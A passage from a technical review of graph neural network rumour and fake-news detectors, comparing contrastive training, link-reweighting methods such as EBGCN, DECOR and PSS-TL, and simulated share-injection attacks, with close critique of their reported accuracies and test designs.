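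Ma and colleagues argue that the most useful pairs are "hard positives", copies of the same cascade that the network does not yet treat as similar. Training pulls the two copies together with strength (1 − p)/τ, where p is the fraction inside the logarithm, so a lower p means a stronger pull. In the example, p is 0.69 for the easy pair and 0.40 for the hard one, so the pull is 0.62 for the easy pair and 1.20 for the hard one. RDCL deliberately generates hard pairs to get this stronger training signal.

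But a pair may be hard because the alteration has removed the evidence. The loss cannot distinguish a copy that looks different for a trivial reason, such as punctuation, from one that looks different because the decisive reply is missing, so it pulls the pair together equally strongly in both cases.

Besides matching copies of one cascade, RDCL also uses the labels to bring altered and original cascades of the same class closer together. This addresses a weakness of the version without labels, which would push apart two false rumours about the same bridge even though the detector should classify both as false. But it also makes training depend more on labels that may be wrong.

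### Which alterations are safe

*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Event Augmentations* (He, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced RDEA, which randomly alters cascades in three ways. It blanks the features of some replies, deletes some links, and selects part of the tree by a random walk from the source post. It then trains the network, without labels, to match each post's representation to that of its own cascade and not to those of other cascades. Finally, it trains a classifier on the labelled cascades.

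He and colleagues made these choices partly because they think a detector should not depend too heavily on any one reply, since malicious users spread falsehoods deliberately and naive users help them by accident. They use the random walk because early reactions differ from later ones, and a detector that always trains on whole cascades might do poorly on young ones. However, a random walk ignores when replies were posted, so it can include one from the third day and leave out one from the first minute.

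*BiMGCL* (Feng et al., 2023) makes similar alterations to both the top-down and bottom-up versions of the tree. After deleting some links at random, it also inserts the same number elsewhere. In the bridge cascade, this could delete the link between Ann and Dee and insert one between Bob and Cal. Dee's reply would then be cut off from the conversation, and Bob, Cal and the source would form a loop. No real reply tree contains a loop, because each reply answers one post. The alteration may still keep the network from relying too much on exact links, but it doesn't imitate a collector that attaches a reply to the wrong post.

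*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Graph Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Sun, Qian and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem of people adding or deleting comments to disguise a rumour. Its method, GACL, trains a module to alter the features of cascades, producing examples that conflict with what the detector has learned. The contrastive loss treats these examples as hard negatives, which the detector must learn to keep apart from the real cascade.

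A learned alteration can expose weaknesses that random deletion would rarely expose. But GACL's module changes lists of numbers, so a change that confuses the detector may not correspond to any comment a person could write. Simulated campaigns can test whether the module prepares a detector for real comments.

RAGCL uses the structure of the tree to decide what to alter. Most replies answer the source post directly. In *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, Cui and Jia (2024) found that only 6% to 11% of these direct replies in four labelled collections received a reply themselves. They conclude that the informative discussion takes place in a few branches and that most unanswered direct replies contribute little.

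They tested this by deleting increasing proportions of the unanswered direct replies and classifying the remaining trees with Bi-GCN. Accuracy held steady or improved. By their counts, such replies make up between 57% and 73% of all replies, so random deletion will mostly remove posts that Bi-GCN doesn't need to classify a tree accurately. This probably explains some of the stability seen in random-damage tests.

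RAGCL's alterations follow three rules. They never touch the source post, they mostly spare posts with long discussions beneath them, and within a discussion they protect a post more than the replies below it. The method measures the importance of each post by its centrality, for example with PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. The probability of dropping post v is

p_v = p · (s_max − s_v) / (s_max − s_mean)

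where s_v is the logarithm of the post's centrality, s_max and s_mean are the maximum and mean over the tree, and p sets the overall rate. The source post gets the lowest centrality in the tree, so that links to it do not all seem important.

In the bridge cascade, Ann's reply, which asks where the bridge is, is the only one that anyone answered, so it has the highest PageRank score and RAGCL never drops it. The replies from Bob, Cal and Dee have equal scores, and with p at 0.3, each has a 37.5% chance of being dropped. RAGCL is therefore as likely to drop Dee's answer as Bob's remark. Centrality measures how much discussion a reply attracted, and a decisive reply may attract little because it ends the discussion.

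On average, though, the rules helped. The table shows the accuracy of a graph convolutional network without contrastive learning, with posts dropped and features blanked at random, and with both alterations guided by centrality.

| Alterations | Weibo | DRWeibo | Twitter15 | Twitter16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 84.4% | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| Random | 94.0% | 86.1% | 83.7% | 86.5% |
| Guided by centrality | 95.3% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 89.6% |

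Random alterations added 1.3 to 1.9 points, and guidance added another 1.3 to 3.1. Results also depended on the centrality measure. On Weibo, PageRank reached 96.2% with the best combination of alterations, while two measures that break the rules scored 93.9% and 93.5%, no better than random alterations. Cui and Jia report the best combination of measure and alterations for each dataset, so some of RAGCL's lead over other systems may come from having more settings to choose from.

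### How RumorGuard learns what to keep

Xia and Jia argue that deleting posts at random can remove the hub of a discussion, and that using centrality to guide deletion can discard a post that has few replies but connects two parts of the conversation. RumorGuard therefore learns which posts to keep.

RumorGuard uses a small network to give every post a score between 0 and 1. It then samples a fixed proportion of the posts, favouring high scores, and keeps the links among them. This sample is the "rationale", the part of the input that should justify the verdict. RumorGuard draws two rationales from each cascade and a "complement" that favours posts with low scores. The complement is drawn separately, so it can share posts with the rationales.

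Two principles guide the scores. Sufficiency means that the rationale should predict the label as well as the whole cascade does. Independence means that, given the rationale, the rest of the cascade should reveal nothing more about the label. RumorGuard tries to achieve each with a contrastive loss:

L_su = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ) ]

L_in = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(c_k/τ) ) ]

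In both, s₊ is the similarity between the two rationales from one cascade. The s_j are similarities to rationales from other cascades, and the c_k are similarities to the complements, including the cascade's own.

The sufficiency loss leaves the matching pair out of the denominator. With the earlier similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, it is −0.80, compared with 0.37 for the standard loss. If the matching pair's similarity drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the sufficiency loss rises by 1.2 to 0.40, while the standard loss rises by 0.54. The pull between the matching pair always has strength 1/τ, which is 2 here, so it doesn't weaken as the two rationales become more alike.

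Suppose the two bridge rationales have a similarity of 0.9, the complement from the same cascade has a similarity of 0.8, and a complement from another cascade has a similarity of 0.1. The independence loss is then 0.70, and it falls to 0.34 if training reduces the 0.8 to 0.1. Minimising this loss encourages the scores to divide the posts into two groups with clearly different content.

Neither formula contains the label, so neither directly enforces the principle behind it. Posts that mention the bridge by name would distinguish this cascade from all the others and give a low sufficiency loss, without showing whether the bridge had fallen. The label enters training through a third term, the ordinary classification loss. This loss also affects the scores, because RumorGuard multiplies each post's representation by its score before summarising the cascade.

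RumorGuard was the most accurate system on all five collections that Xia and Jia used:

| Accuracy | Twitter15 | Twitter16 | Weibo | Weibo21 | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 83.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% | 80.5% | 87.9% |
| RDEA | 87.5% | 87.4% | 93.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| GACL | 86.9% | 86.1% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 87.9% |
| RAGCL | 87.8% | 86.9% | 94.4% | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| RumorGuard | 88.3% | 88.2% | 95.6% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
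| without the sufficiency loss | 86.6% | 86.3% | 95.1% | 85.9% | 82.2% |
| without the independence loss | 87.8% | 87.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 82.2% |

Its lead over the next-best system ranges from 0.5 points on Twitter15 (about eight posts) to 2.6 points on PolitiFact (about eight stories). On the four larger collections, the sufficiency loss adds more to accuracy than the independence loss, and removing the independence loss lowers accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.7 points.

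The PolitiFact results are odd because removing either loss lowers the score by exactly the same 9.8 points, to well below Bi-GCN's. Xia and Jia think that the two losses together stop the detector from overfitting to noisy replies when it has little training data. Unstable training on a collection of 314 stories could also explain the results.

### Ordinary accuracy is weak evidence of robustness

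The scores in both tables all come from ordinary test data. Xia and Jia nevertheless treat the contrastive methods' higher scores than older methods as confirmation that contrastive learning makes detectors more robust to noise. Feng et al. also describe BiMGCL as more robust. They measured its accuracy on ordinary and early cascades and removed its components one by one, but they did not damage any test cascades.

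This inference is plausible because real cascades contain irrelevant replies and missing posts, so a system that handles them better should score higher even on ordinary data. But altered copies also give a network more varied examples to learn from, which can raise accuracy even on clean data. We can't separate these two effects using the score on ordinary data alone. Feng et al. offer the second explanation themselves when they say that training without alterations suffers from a lack of samples.

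Nor does it settle which alterations are best. These are the scores on Twitter15 and Twitter16, in that order, from three papers:

| System | Feng et al. | Cui and Jia | Xia and Jia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | 83.6%, 86.4% | 84.4%, 88.0% | 83.7%, 83.2% |
| RDEA | 85.3%, 87.7% | – | 87.5%, 87.4% |
| GACL | – | 84.6%, 89.1% | 86.9%, 86.1% |
| RAGCL | – | 86.7%, 90.5% | 87.8%, 86.9% |
| BiMGCL | 88.2%, 89.0% | – | – |
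| RumorGuard | – | – | 88.3%, 88.2% |

The evidence that contrastive training improves on Bi-GCN is consistent, but the ranking of the contrastive methods varies between papers. GACL leads Bi-GCN on Twitter15 by 0.2 points in one paper and by 3.2 in another. When Xia and Jia reran the systems, RDEA's random alterations beat RAGCL's guided ones on Twitter16, which goes against Cui and Jia's finding that guidance adds about three points.

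Popular benchmarks contain many highly similar posts about the same event, all with the same label. Wu and Hooi (2022) conclude in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* that this leads researchers to severely overestimate detectors. If posts are split randomly between training and test sets, a detector can score well by recognising the event, so Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided random splits. Such a detector would also pass most damage tests, because the wording of the source post identifies the event however many replies are missing.

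He and colleagues tested RDEA's "robustness" differently, by reducing the number of labelled training examples. RDEA's advantage over Bi-GCN grew as labels became scarcer. This is useful where labels are expensive, but a detector that learns well from few labels can still fail when a reply is missing.

Xia and Jia's early-detection test comes closer to measuring the effect of noise. Detectors including RAGCL and RDEA performed slightly worse on Twitter16 after 12 hours, while RumorGuard stayed stable. RAGCL and RDEA had both trained on altered copies, so that training did not fully protect them from whatever the later comments contained. Xia and Jia did not examine the late comments separately to confirm that noise was the cause. Twitter16 contains 818 cascades, and it is the only one of the four collections they tested for which they report these drops.

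### Training and testing on the same damage

Even a test that actually damages the cascades can overstate how reliable a detector is if the detector was trained on the same kind of damage. A detector trained on thousands of cascades with random links missing should handle more of them, but it may not handle a reply attached to the wrong post or a misleading reply that someone added.

Bi-GCN's standard training deletes a fifth of the links in each round but never blanks a reply's features, and Chen and colleagues found that its performance on PolitiFact fell when features were masked. PSS-TL did not train on masked copies, so its stability under masking is more impressive than the same result would be for RDEA. RDCL's training combines noise in the text with changes to the structure, much the same kinds of perturbation that had reduced the older detectors' performance. Evidence that RDCL had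 learned something more general would require it to withstand a kind of damage left out of its training.

A better experiment would train separate versions of one detector on deleted links, blanked features and misplaced replies, then test each version, without further training, on all three kinds of damage. If the version trained on deleted links also stayed accurate when replies were misplaced, that would be evidence of general robustness. Zhuang and colleagues took a step towards this by testing their RERD system on both noisy and incomplete spread.

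The usual alterations also miss some of the most common kinds of real damage. RDEA, RAGCL and BiMGCL never blank the source post's features, yet the source posts of reported rumours on Weibo are often missing. Random deletion removes posts independently of one another, whereas a suspension removes everything one user wrote, and deleting an account may remove a whole branch of the conversation.

Researchers sometimes have cascades with real damage but exclude them before testing. Weibo21 originally had 9,128 posts without their cascades, and Xia and Jia retrieved the replies from Weibo. Deleted posts and platform restrictions left them with 5,266 complete cascades, and they tested RumorGuard on those. The other 42% would have been harder to score, but a detector on a live platform has to work with records like these.

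## Comparisons of methods that discount or repair doubtful links

Training on altered copies makes a detector less sensitive to damage in general, but it does not identify the doubtful links in a particular cascade. Other methods try to assess each link. Most give it a weight, so that less information passes along a doubtful link, much as Xia and Jia's RumorGuard weights each post. Some build a new set of links instead. To recognise a bad link, some methods compare the text of the two posts it joins, while others count the people who shared both.

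### Weighting replies by their text

In *Towards Propagation Uncertainty*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2021) introduced EBGCN, which adds a step to Bi-GCN to adjust the links. They doubt the recorded links because people who start rumours arrange fake supporting replies and get opposing ones removed, and because researchers collect only part of a cascade, with links that sometimes depend on an annotator's judgement.

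EBGCN recalculates the weight of the link between posts i and j from the difference between their features:

g_t = f_t( ‖h_i − h_j‖ )

A_new(i, j) = A_old(i, j) · Σ_t σ( w_t · g_t + b_t )

h_i and h_j are the two posts' current features, f_t is a small learned network, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum runs over several kinds of link that the network learns during training, and w_t and b_t are learned numbers for each kind. The old weight starts at 1 for every recorded link and 0 for every other pair of posts.

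The formula for a link's new weight multiplies by the old weight, so a link that starts at 0 stays at 0. EBGCN can therefore weaken a false link but can't restore a missing one, even though incomplete collection is one of the problems Wei and colleagues set out to solve.

The bridge cascade also shows that a reply's difference from its neighbour is an ambiguous sign, because it can mean that the reply is irrelevant or that it disagrees. Suppose again that each post has a single feature, 1 if it disputes the claim and 0 if it does not. Dee's reply then differs from Ann's by 1, and every other linked pair differs by 0. If the network learns the weight σ(2 − 4 · difference), which favours similar posts, the link between Dee and Ann gets a weight of 0.12 and the others get 0.88. Dee's objection now reaches the source post with a strength of 0.03 instead of 0.12. The opposite rule, σ(4 · difference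 − 2), does no better, because it strengthens Dee's link to Ann but weakens Ann's link to the source. Real posts have thousands of features, which give the network much more information but do not remove the ambiguity.

The "Bayesian" part of EBGCN is an extra loss. For each kind of link, the network fits a bell curve to describe how uncertain the weight is, and training penalises any mismatch between this curve and the weights inferred from the posts. The total loss is

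L = γ · L_class + (1 − γ) · L_link

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss and L_link is the penalty. Wei and colleagues report that accuracy was worst at γ = 0, and conclude that the link penalty helps because γ = 0 removes it. But in their formula, γ = 0 removes the classification loss. If the formula is right, the worst score came from a network that had learned nothing from the labels, and it is no evidence for the penalty.

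In tests by Wei and colleagues, EBGCN beat Bi-GCN on all three collections. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.2% on Twitter15 and from 88.5% to 91.5% on Twitter16. The gain on PHEME was far larger, from 49.2% to 69.0%, in a harder test with 2,402 rumours, three labels and a different news event held out each time. Bi-GCN's accuracy there was only slightly better than the 44% that a classifier would score by labelling every rumour "true". When both systems used word embeddings instead of word counts, the gap narrowed from 20 points to 15. Wei and colleagues chose EBGCN's settings by testing on one of the five Twitter folds and on PHEME's Charlie Hebdo event, which may have inflated its results somewhat.

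They did not add false links to any cascade or delete real ones, so these gains do not show that EBGCN detects bad links. Their one worked example suggests that it instead discounts irrelevant replies, which are semantic rather than structural noise. In a false rumour from PHEME, EBGCN reduced the weight of the link between the source post and a reply that had nothing to do with the rumour. That link was correct, because the user had replied to the source post.

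*Source Detection in Complex Networks* (2026), a survey of ways to trace where something started to spread, discusses EBGCN as a possible tool for this, with the warning that classifying rumours well does not demonstrate accurate inference of where they began. The survey calls for tests on outbreaks with known origins and controlled errors in the links. It also describes an advantage of keeping an estimate of each link's reliability, because a single completed network hides how uncertain the possible paths are.

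### Rebuilding the graph

UPSR, which Wei and several of the same colleagues published in 2022, goes further than reweighting. As Chen and colleagues describe it, UPSR uses Gaussian estimation to build a reconstructed graph from the recorded one. Gaussian estimation represents something as a bell curve instead of a single value, and the curve's width can express doubt. The reconstructed graph could in principle contain links that the collector missed, which EBGCN's multiplication cannot add. It could also link people who never read each other's posts.

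UPSR's advantage over Bi-GCN depends heavily on the dataset. Chen and colleagues found UPSR 6.8 percentage points more accurate on PolitiFact. *MPPFND* (2025) tested both, using features from the language model BERT, on a newer collection of stories that spread across several platforms. UPSR's accuracy was 67.9% and Bi-GCN's was 67.7%. The published accuracies all fit a test set of 501 stories, which would make the difference a single story. Bi-GCN had a slightly higher F1 score. A version of GPT-4o that did not use the record of spread was 69.5% accurate.

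### Using doubtful links to make training copies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning with Edge-Wise Augmentation for Rumor Detection*, used link weights in contrastive training. Their system, UICL, makes two copies of each cascade. It reweights the links in one copy, using almost the same formula as EBGCN, and deletes a random fifth of the links in the other. UICL first learns, without labels, to give the two copies similar representations, then trains on labelled cascades with the reweighted links.

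Liu and colleagues also blame deceptive rumour producers and limited data for unreliable links, but they add that real relationships vary in strength. A table that records links as ones and zeros treats a reply from a close contact the same as a reply from a stranger. On this view, an accurate link can still deserve a low weight.

UICL scored 86.8% on Twitter15, 90.7% on Twitter16 and 92.0% on Weibo. The next best system, the contrastive GACL, scored 0.2 to 1.1 points lower. When given only the first five minutes of posts, UICL scored 83%, 81% and 89% on the same three datasets.

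When Liu and colleagues used only one kind of copy, either reweighted or with links deleted, accuracy was somewhat higher than Bi-GCN's but well below that of versions combining two kinds. UICL's gain therefore seems to come more from comparing different copies than from the inferred weights alone.

They also examined a true rumour with 200 tweets to see whether the weights made sense. Their text counts 119 links in it, but their chart of the weights shows 196. Of those, 186 had a weight below 0.5, and 147 had a weight below 0.1. They then classified the cascade in three ways:

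| Links used | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|
| All links, with equal weights | 66.0% |
| All links, with inferred weights | 72.8% |
| Only links with a weight of at least 0.5 | 71.6% |

Going by the chart, UICL did better with ten links than with all 196 at equal weight. It may have found the ten that mattered, but its final classifier also receives the text of the source post and the average text of the whole cascade directly, so deleting 95% of the links changes neither. UICL had already produced the right label with the original links, so the weights made it more confident without correcting a mistake.

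### Weighting news stories by their common sharers

*DECOR* (Wu and Hooi, 2023) links news stories instead of replies. It connects two stories if the same active users, meaning those with at least three reposts, shared both. If Cal and forty others shared both the bridge story and a story about a flooded tunnel, the link between the stories has a weight of about 41. The GNN then passes information between stories with similar audiences.

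Popular stories have many sharers in common, whether they are true or false. Wu and Hooi therefore assume that harmful links connect a real story with a fake one, and that these links arise mostly by chance when both stories are popular. To judge a link, they compare the number of common sharers with the number expected from the two stories' popularity.

They start from a standard statistical model of networks, the degree-corrected stochastic blockmodel. In this model, the number of common sharers C follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent events. Its average is higher if the stories have the same label. The evidence that two stories have the same label is then the ratio

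LR = e^( −(d_i · d_j / m²) · (p − q) ) · (p/q)^C

where d_i and d_j are the total weights of the two stories' links, which measure popularity, and m is the number of links in the graph. The rates p and q apply to pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. A ratio above 1 favours the same label.

Suppose two popular stories have 36 common sharers, where the average would be 60 if their labels matched and 30 if they differed. Under a Poisson model, the likelihood ratio of matching to differing labels is e^(−30) · 2^36, or about 0.006, which is strong evidence that one story is real and the other fake. For two obscure stories with 3 common sharers and corresponding averages of 2 and 1, the ratio is e^(−1) · 2^3, or about 2.9. Three common sharers therefore favour a match between the obscure stories, even though 36 count against one between the popular stories. The model probably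 exaggerates the evidence, since it treats sharers as independent and real users often share things in groups.

Wu and Hooi do not use this formula directly. They train a small neural network that takes the same three numbers (C, d_i and d_j) and gives each link a score M between 0 and 1, then multiply:

Â = C · M + I

In this formula, C is the table of common-sharer counts, M is the table of scores, and I adds a link from each story to itself. DECOR trains the GNN and learns the scores at the same time. Like EBGCN, it can only weaken existing links.

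The data supported the assumption about common sharers well. In PolitiFact, GossipCop and four other collections, on topics that included Covid-19 and the war in Syria, pairs of one real and one fake story generally had the fewest common sharers relative to their popularity, and pairs of fake stories usually had the most. But the links that DECOR weakens are also accurate, and a perfect record would still contain them all, because the same people did share both stories.

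DECOR raised a plain graph convolutional network's accuracy from 89.7% to 94.8% on PolitiFact and from 91.5% to 93.1% on GossipCop. Wu and Hooi tested on the most recent fifth of the stories, which is closer to real use than a random split. The PolitiFact test set has about 99 stories, so the gain there is about five stories. They report that the improvement is statistically significant, but their test compared 20 training runs, so it rules out luck in training but not in the selection of stories. The GossipCop gain is smaller in percentage points but more convincing, because it amounts to roughly 54 stories out of 3,320.

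Wu and Hooi also tried two general methods for cleaning up graphs, Pro-GNN and RS-GNN, which discount links between items with dissimilar features. On PolitiFact these scored 77.5% and 74.4%, far below the score of the network that used the links as recorded. Their explanation is that two stories on different topics can have the same kind of audience and the same label, so dissimilar text is a poor reason to cut the link between them.

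A version of DECOR that used only the popularity of the two stories often beat the plain network. However, fake stories attracted more engagement than real ones in PolitiFact but less in GossipCop, so scores learned on one collection could mislead a detector on the other. Anyone with spare accounts can also change all three numbers by adding shares.

### Separate teachers for text and structure

EBGCN uses text to weight links and then uses those links to combine text, so garbled text can produce bad link weights, which can then spread the garbled text. Chen and colleagues gave PSS-TL separate teachers to break this loop.

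The text teacher is a plain neural network that takes only the text of the news story as input. The structure teacher is a GNN on a graph that links stories shared by the same users, and it reweights those links much as DECOR does. It represents each story by an arbitrary identity number, from which it learns a list of features, and it receives no text.

A student network then learns from the true labels and both teachers. It combines the posts within each story's cascade, and then combines the results for stories with common sharers. One loss pulls the student's predicted probabilities towards each teacher's, and a contrastive loss does the same for their internal representations. The structure teacher's predictions get a weight of λ and the text teacher's get 1 − λ. The student did best with λ at 0.2 on PolitiFact and 0.1 on GossipCop, which means the text teacher's predictions counted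 four times as much as the structure teacher's on PolitiFact and nine times as much on GossipCop.

Chen and colleagues first published PSS-TL at a European machine learning conference in 2024, so the system in the 2026 preprint is not new. The newest method it is compared with is DECOR, from 2023. *Noise-Filtering Enhanced Graph Transformer for Robust Fake News Detection* (2026) introduces a later method, NEGT, which models the depth of the spread and relationships between users at several scales. The paper reports that NEGT is more accurate and more robust to noise than current methods.

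### How much the PolitiFact ranking can support

PSS-TL had the highest accuracy in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The table uses the versions of PSS-TL and DECOR built on a graph convolutional network.

| System | PolitiFact | Gap to PSS-TL, in stories out of 62 | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-TL | 93.23% | – | 97.71% |
| UPSR | 91.46% | 1.1 | 96.86% |
| EBGCN | 89.87% | 2.1 | 96.70% |
| DECOR | 88.71% | 2.8 | 97.22% |
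| Bi-GCN | 84.62% | 5.3 | 96.06% |

The accuracy scores confirm that the test set had 62 stories. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of PSS-TL one at a time, its accuracy was always 88.71%, 90.32% or 91.94%, which correspond to 55, 56 and 57 correct answers out of 62.

An accuracy of 93% on 62 stories has a margin of error of about six points either way from the choice of stories alone. The scores of UPSR, EBGCN and DECOR all fall within that margin. Averaging five runs does little to reduce this error if all five use the same stories. A version of DECOR built on a graph attention network scored 91.29%, almost the same as UPSR, so the choice of network inside DECOR matters about as much as the choice of method.

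Chen and colleagues report that PSS-TL's accuracy varied by 0.18 points over five runs, compared with 2.43 for UPSR and 3.00 for EBGCN. The 0.18 must be an error or measure something other than the standard deviation. PSS-TL's average of 93.23% means 289 correct answers in five runs of 62, so the runs can't all have had the same score. The smallest possible standard deviation is 0.65 points, which would occur if four runs got 58 right and one got 57.

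Bi-GCN's score of 84.62% cannot be the average of five runs on 62 test stories, but it can be the average of five runs on 221, with 935 correct answers out of 1,105. The scores of several simpler systems in the comparison are also possible with 221 stories. Dou and colleagues' original split used about that many stories for testing, which left fewer than 100 for training. If Chen and colleagues took these baseline scores from that split, Bi-GCN learned from less than half as many stories as PSS-TL, and part of the 8.6-point gap is due to the training data.

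GossipCop has about 1,093 test stories, so its scores are more precise, but the systems' scores are much closer together. PSS-TL leads DECOR by about five stories and Bi-GCN by about 18.

The results of removing one teacher at a time don't show whether separate teachers prevent interference. On PolitiFact, PSS-TL gave about two fewer correct answers without the text teacher and about one fewer without the structure teacher. On GossipCop, removing either teacher lowered performance by at most half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues did not compare two separate teachers with one teacher that learns from text and structure together, which would test the idea.

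They also trained three systems on PolitiFact and tested them on CoAID, a small collection of health claims about Covid-19. PSS-TL scored 92.1%, DECOR 89.5% and UPSR 84.2%. These scores are consistent with a test set of 38 claims, and about nine in ten of CoAID's claims are true. A classifier that always answers "true" should therefore classify about as many claims correctly as DECOR and about one fewer than PSS-TL.

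### Why masking both text and links does more harm

Chen and colleagues' main evidence that feature noise and link noise interfere with each other is that EBGCN, UPSR and DECOR did worst on PolitiFact when half the features and half the links were masked together. PSS-TL also lost accuracy, but less. Even if the combined loss exceeded the sum of the two separate losses, that would not prove that one kind of noise had corrupted the other.

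Suppose a detector can classify a story correctly from either its text or its links. Masking half the texts does no harm because the detector can still use the links, and masking half the links does no harm because it can still use the texts. Masking half of each at random leaves a quarter of the stories with neither. The combined loss is then far larger than the sum of the separate losses, which is zero. This happens because text and links serve as backups for each other, not because either kind of damage makes the other worse.

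The interference that Chen and colleagues describe could well happen in EBGCN. If masking blanks the features of two linked posts, the difference between them is zero, so EBGCN gives their link the same weight as a link between two identical posts. When masking blanks a random half of the posts, this affects a quarter of the links. But garbled text cannot distort DECOR's weights, because DECOR calculates them only from counts of sharers. DECOR still did worse under mixed masking than under either kind alone, so at least in its case the cause is probably something other than this interference.

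Researchers could distinguish between these explanations for EBGCN by blanking the features only in the step that calculates the link weights. Any loss of accuracy would then have to come from bad weights.

PSS-TL may also have had an advantage in these tests unrelated to its teachers. Chen and colleagues say they masked the "news propagation graph", but do not make clear whether they also masked the student's second source of structure, the graph of stories with common sharers. If that graph stayed intact, PSS-TL could use a complete set of links that Bi-GCN, EBGCN and UPSR lacked.

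### When a detector improves after losing links

Masking links sometimes made UPSR more accurate, and Chen and colleagues say that some methods "may benefit" from structural noise. On PolitiFact, an improvement of one or two stories would be well within UPSR's usual variation between runs. But the improvement may also be real, because removing a link to an irrelevant reply can make the useful features clearer. That may be why Bi-GCN did no worse, and sometimes better, when Cui and Jia deleted unanswered direct replies.

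If UPSR really does improve after random deletion, it had been relying on harmful links that its reconstruction had not dealt with. A method that is good at discounting unhelpful links should already have discounted these. Such an improvement is therefore poor evidence of robustness, especially on PolitiFact and GossipCop, where Karn and Jensen found that links add little.

Masking is also an odd way to test EBGCN and DECOR, which can weaken false links but cannot restore missing ones. In a fairer test, researchers would attach some replies to the wrong posts, or add shares by accounts that never shared the story, and record every change. They could then check whether the false links received lower weights than the real ones and whether accuracy recovered. None of the experiments on EBGCN, UICL, DECOR or PSS-TL did this, so there is still no direct evidence that any of these methods can tell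 a false link from a true one.

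## Simulated campaigns that add shares

Researchers simulate campaigns to test how well a detector withstands deliberate manipulation, since deleting or masking links at random only tests it against accidental data loss. They take recorded data, use a program to add shares from some of the accounts, and count how many stories the detector then gets wrong.

Even one added share can matter, as the bridge story shows. In a user-post graph, Cal's share connects the bridge post to the thirty fake stories he has shared. If the hoaxer buys an account that has shared thirty real stories and uses it to share the bridge post, a GNN mixes in features from both groups of stories, so Cal's history counts for less.

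### A few hundred fake shares

Wang and colleagues simulated campaigns with three groups of accounts: bots, "cyborgs" that people and software run together, and paid crowd workers. On PolitiFact they used 100 bots with one new share each, 50 cyborgs with three each and 20 workers with five each, for a total of 350 new shares in a graph that already had more than a million. On GossipCop, 1,600 accounts could add 3,000 shares. The campaigns targeted 62 PolitiFact posts and 1,547 GossipCop posts.

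The group names refer only to sharing histories. A "bot" was any account in the data with one share, a "cyborg" had more than ten, and a "worker" had more than twenty. In all three groups, every share was of real news. The experiment therefore estimates what accounts with such histories could do, not how well software can imitate people.

A reinforcement-learning program chose the shares by trial and error, guided by the output of a stand-in detector. In the main tests, the accounts shared stories other than the targets, which changed the graph around the targets. Wang and colleagues tested three standard GNNs: the graph convolutional network (GCN); the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour; and GraphSAGE, which handles a post's own features separately from its neighbours'.

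| Success rate on fake stories | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, random shares | 45% | 14% | 13% |
| PolitiFact, chosen shares | 92% | 33% | 28% |
| GossipCop, random shares | 28% | 6% | 25% |
| GossipCop, chosen shares | 64% | 21% | 36% |

The GCN was by far the easiest detector to mislead, but choosing the shares did not always work better than adding random ones. The program misled the GCN on 31% of PolitiFact's real stories, slightly less than random shares did. On GossipCop's real stories the figure was 89%, so a campaign like this could also make true stories look false.

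All these rates include stories that the detector would have misjudged anyway. Wang and colleagues report accuracy without the attack only for each dataset as a whole. On PolitiFact it was 80% for GraphSAGE and 86% for GAT, so some of GraphSAGE's 28% is probably not due to the attack.

Wang and colleagues separately grouped PolitiFact's fake stories by how confident GAT had been about them before the attack. The attack succeeded 33% of the time when GAT's estimate had been between 0.5 and 0.7, and 18% of the time otherwise. The main result for GAT is also 33%, which is possible only if almost every target came from the first group. That result may therefore describe mostly stories that GAT was already close to getting wrong.

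Combining the three groups of accounts made the attack on GAT more effective. On PolitiFact's fake stories, each group alone had a success rate between 8% and 17%, about half the combined rate or less. Against GCN, cyborgs alone did almost as well as all three groups together.

Widely shared stories were harder to flip. With only ten worker accounts on PolitiFact, the success rate against the GCN was 30% for fake stories with fewer than 10 shares, 15% for those with 10 to 99, and 6% for those with 100 or more, plausibly because a few new sharers barely change a crowd of hundreds. But part of the pattern may have existed before the attack. The success rates against GAT were 16%, 14% and 3%, and the first two are about the same as its ordinary error rate, so GAT may already have been better at judging popular stories.

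### Doubling a story's sharers

Wang and colleagues did not attack detectors that read propagation trees, arguing that an attacker would need a great many accounts and that simple checks for unusual activity would catch them. Zhu and colleagues tested such detectors by allowing the attacker that many accounts. Their attack, GAFSI, can double the number of accounts sharing a story, for example from 130 to 260.

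This black-box attack uses stand-in detectors to guide which accounts it uses, where their posts join the tree and which existing posts they copy. Zhu and colleagues trained the detectors on 20% of the stories, used 10% for validation and attacked the remaining 70%. They repeated each attack ten times.

The table shows the percentage of fake stories that each detector misjudged before the attack, after random shares and after GAFSI.

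| Detector | PolitiFact: before | random | GAFSI | GossipCop: before | random | GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 20% | 16% | 100% | 2% | 1% | 57% |
| GraphSAGE | 27% | 30% | 85% | 10% | 9% | 92% |
| GAT | 21% | 24% | 70% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| DECOR | 18% | 31% | 92% | 7% | 6% | 78% |
| UPFD with GCN | 26% | 29% | 98% | 2% | 2% | 85% |
| UPFD with GraphSAGE | 26% | 35% | 96% | 2% | 3% | 68% |
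| UPFD with GAT | 27% | 26% | 48% | 2% | 3% | 75% |
| Bi-GCN | 21% | 22% | 91% | 4% | 5% | 63% |

Randomly adding enough sharers to double their number changed the error rate on PolitiFact by at most four percentage points for six of the eight detectors. Adding the same number of deliberately chosen shares raised it by 21 to 80 points. A detector can therefore pass a random-damage test easily and still fail against an opponent who adds the same number of shares.

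DECOR's result is surprising because Wu and Hooi designed it for noisy links, but it evaluates links using counts of sharers, which the fake shares change. DECOR did better on real stories, where its error rate rose from 10% to 37% on PolitiFact and from 4% to 24% on GossipCop.

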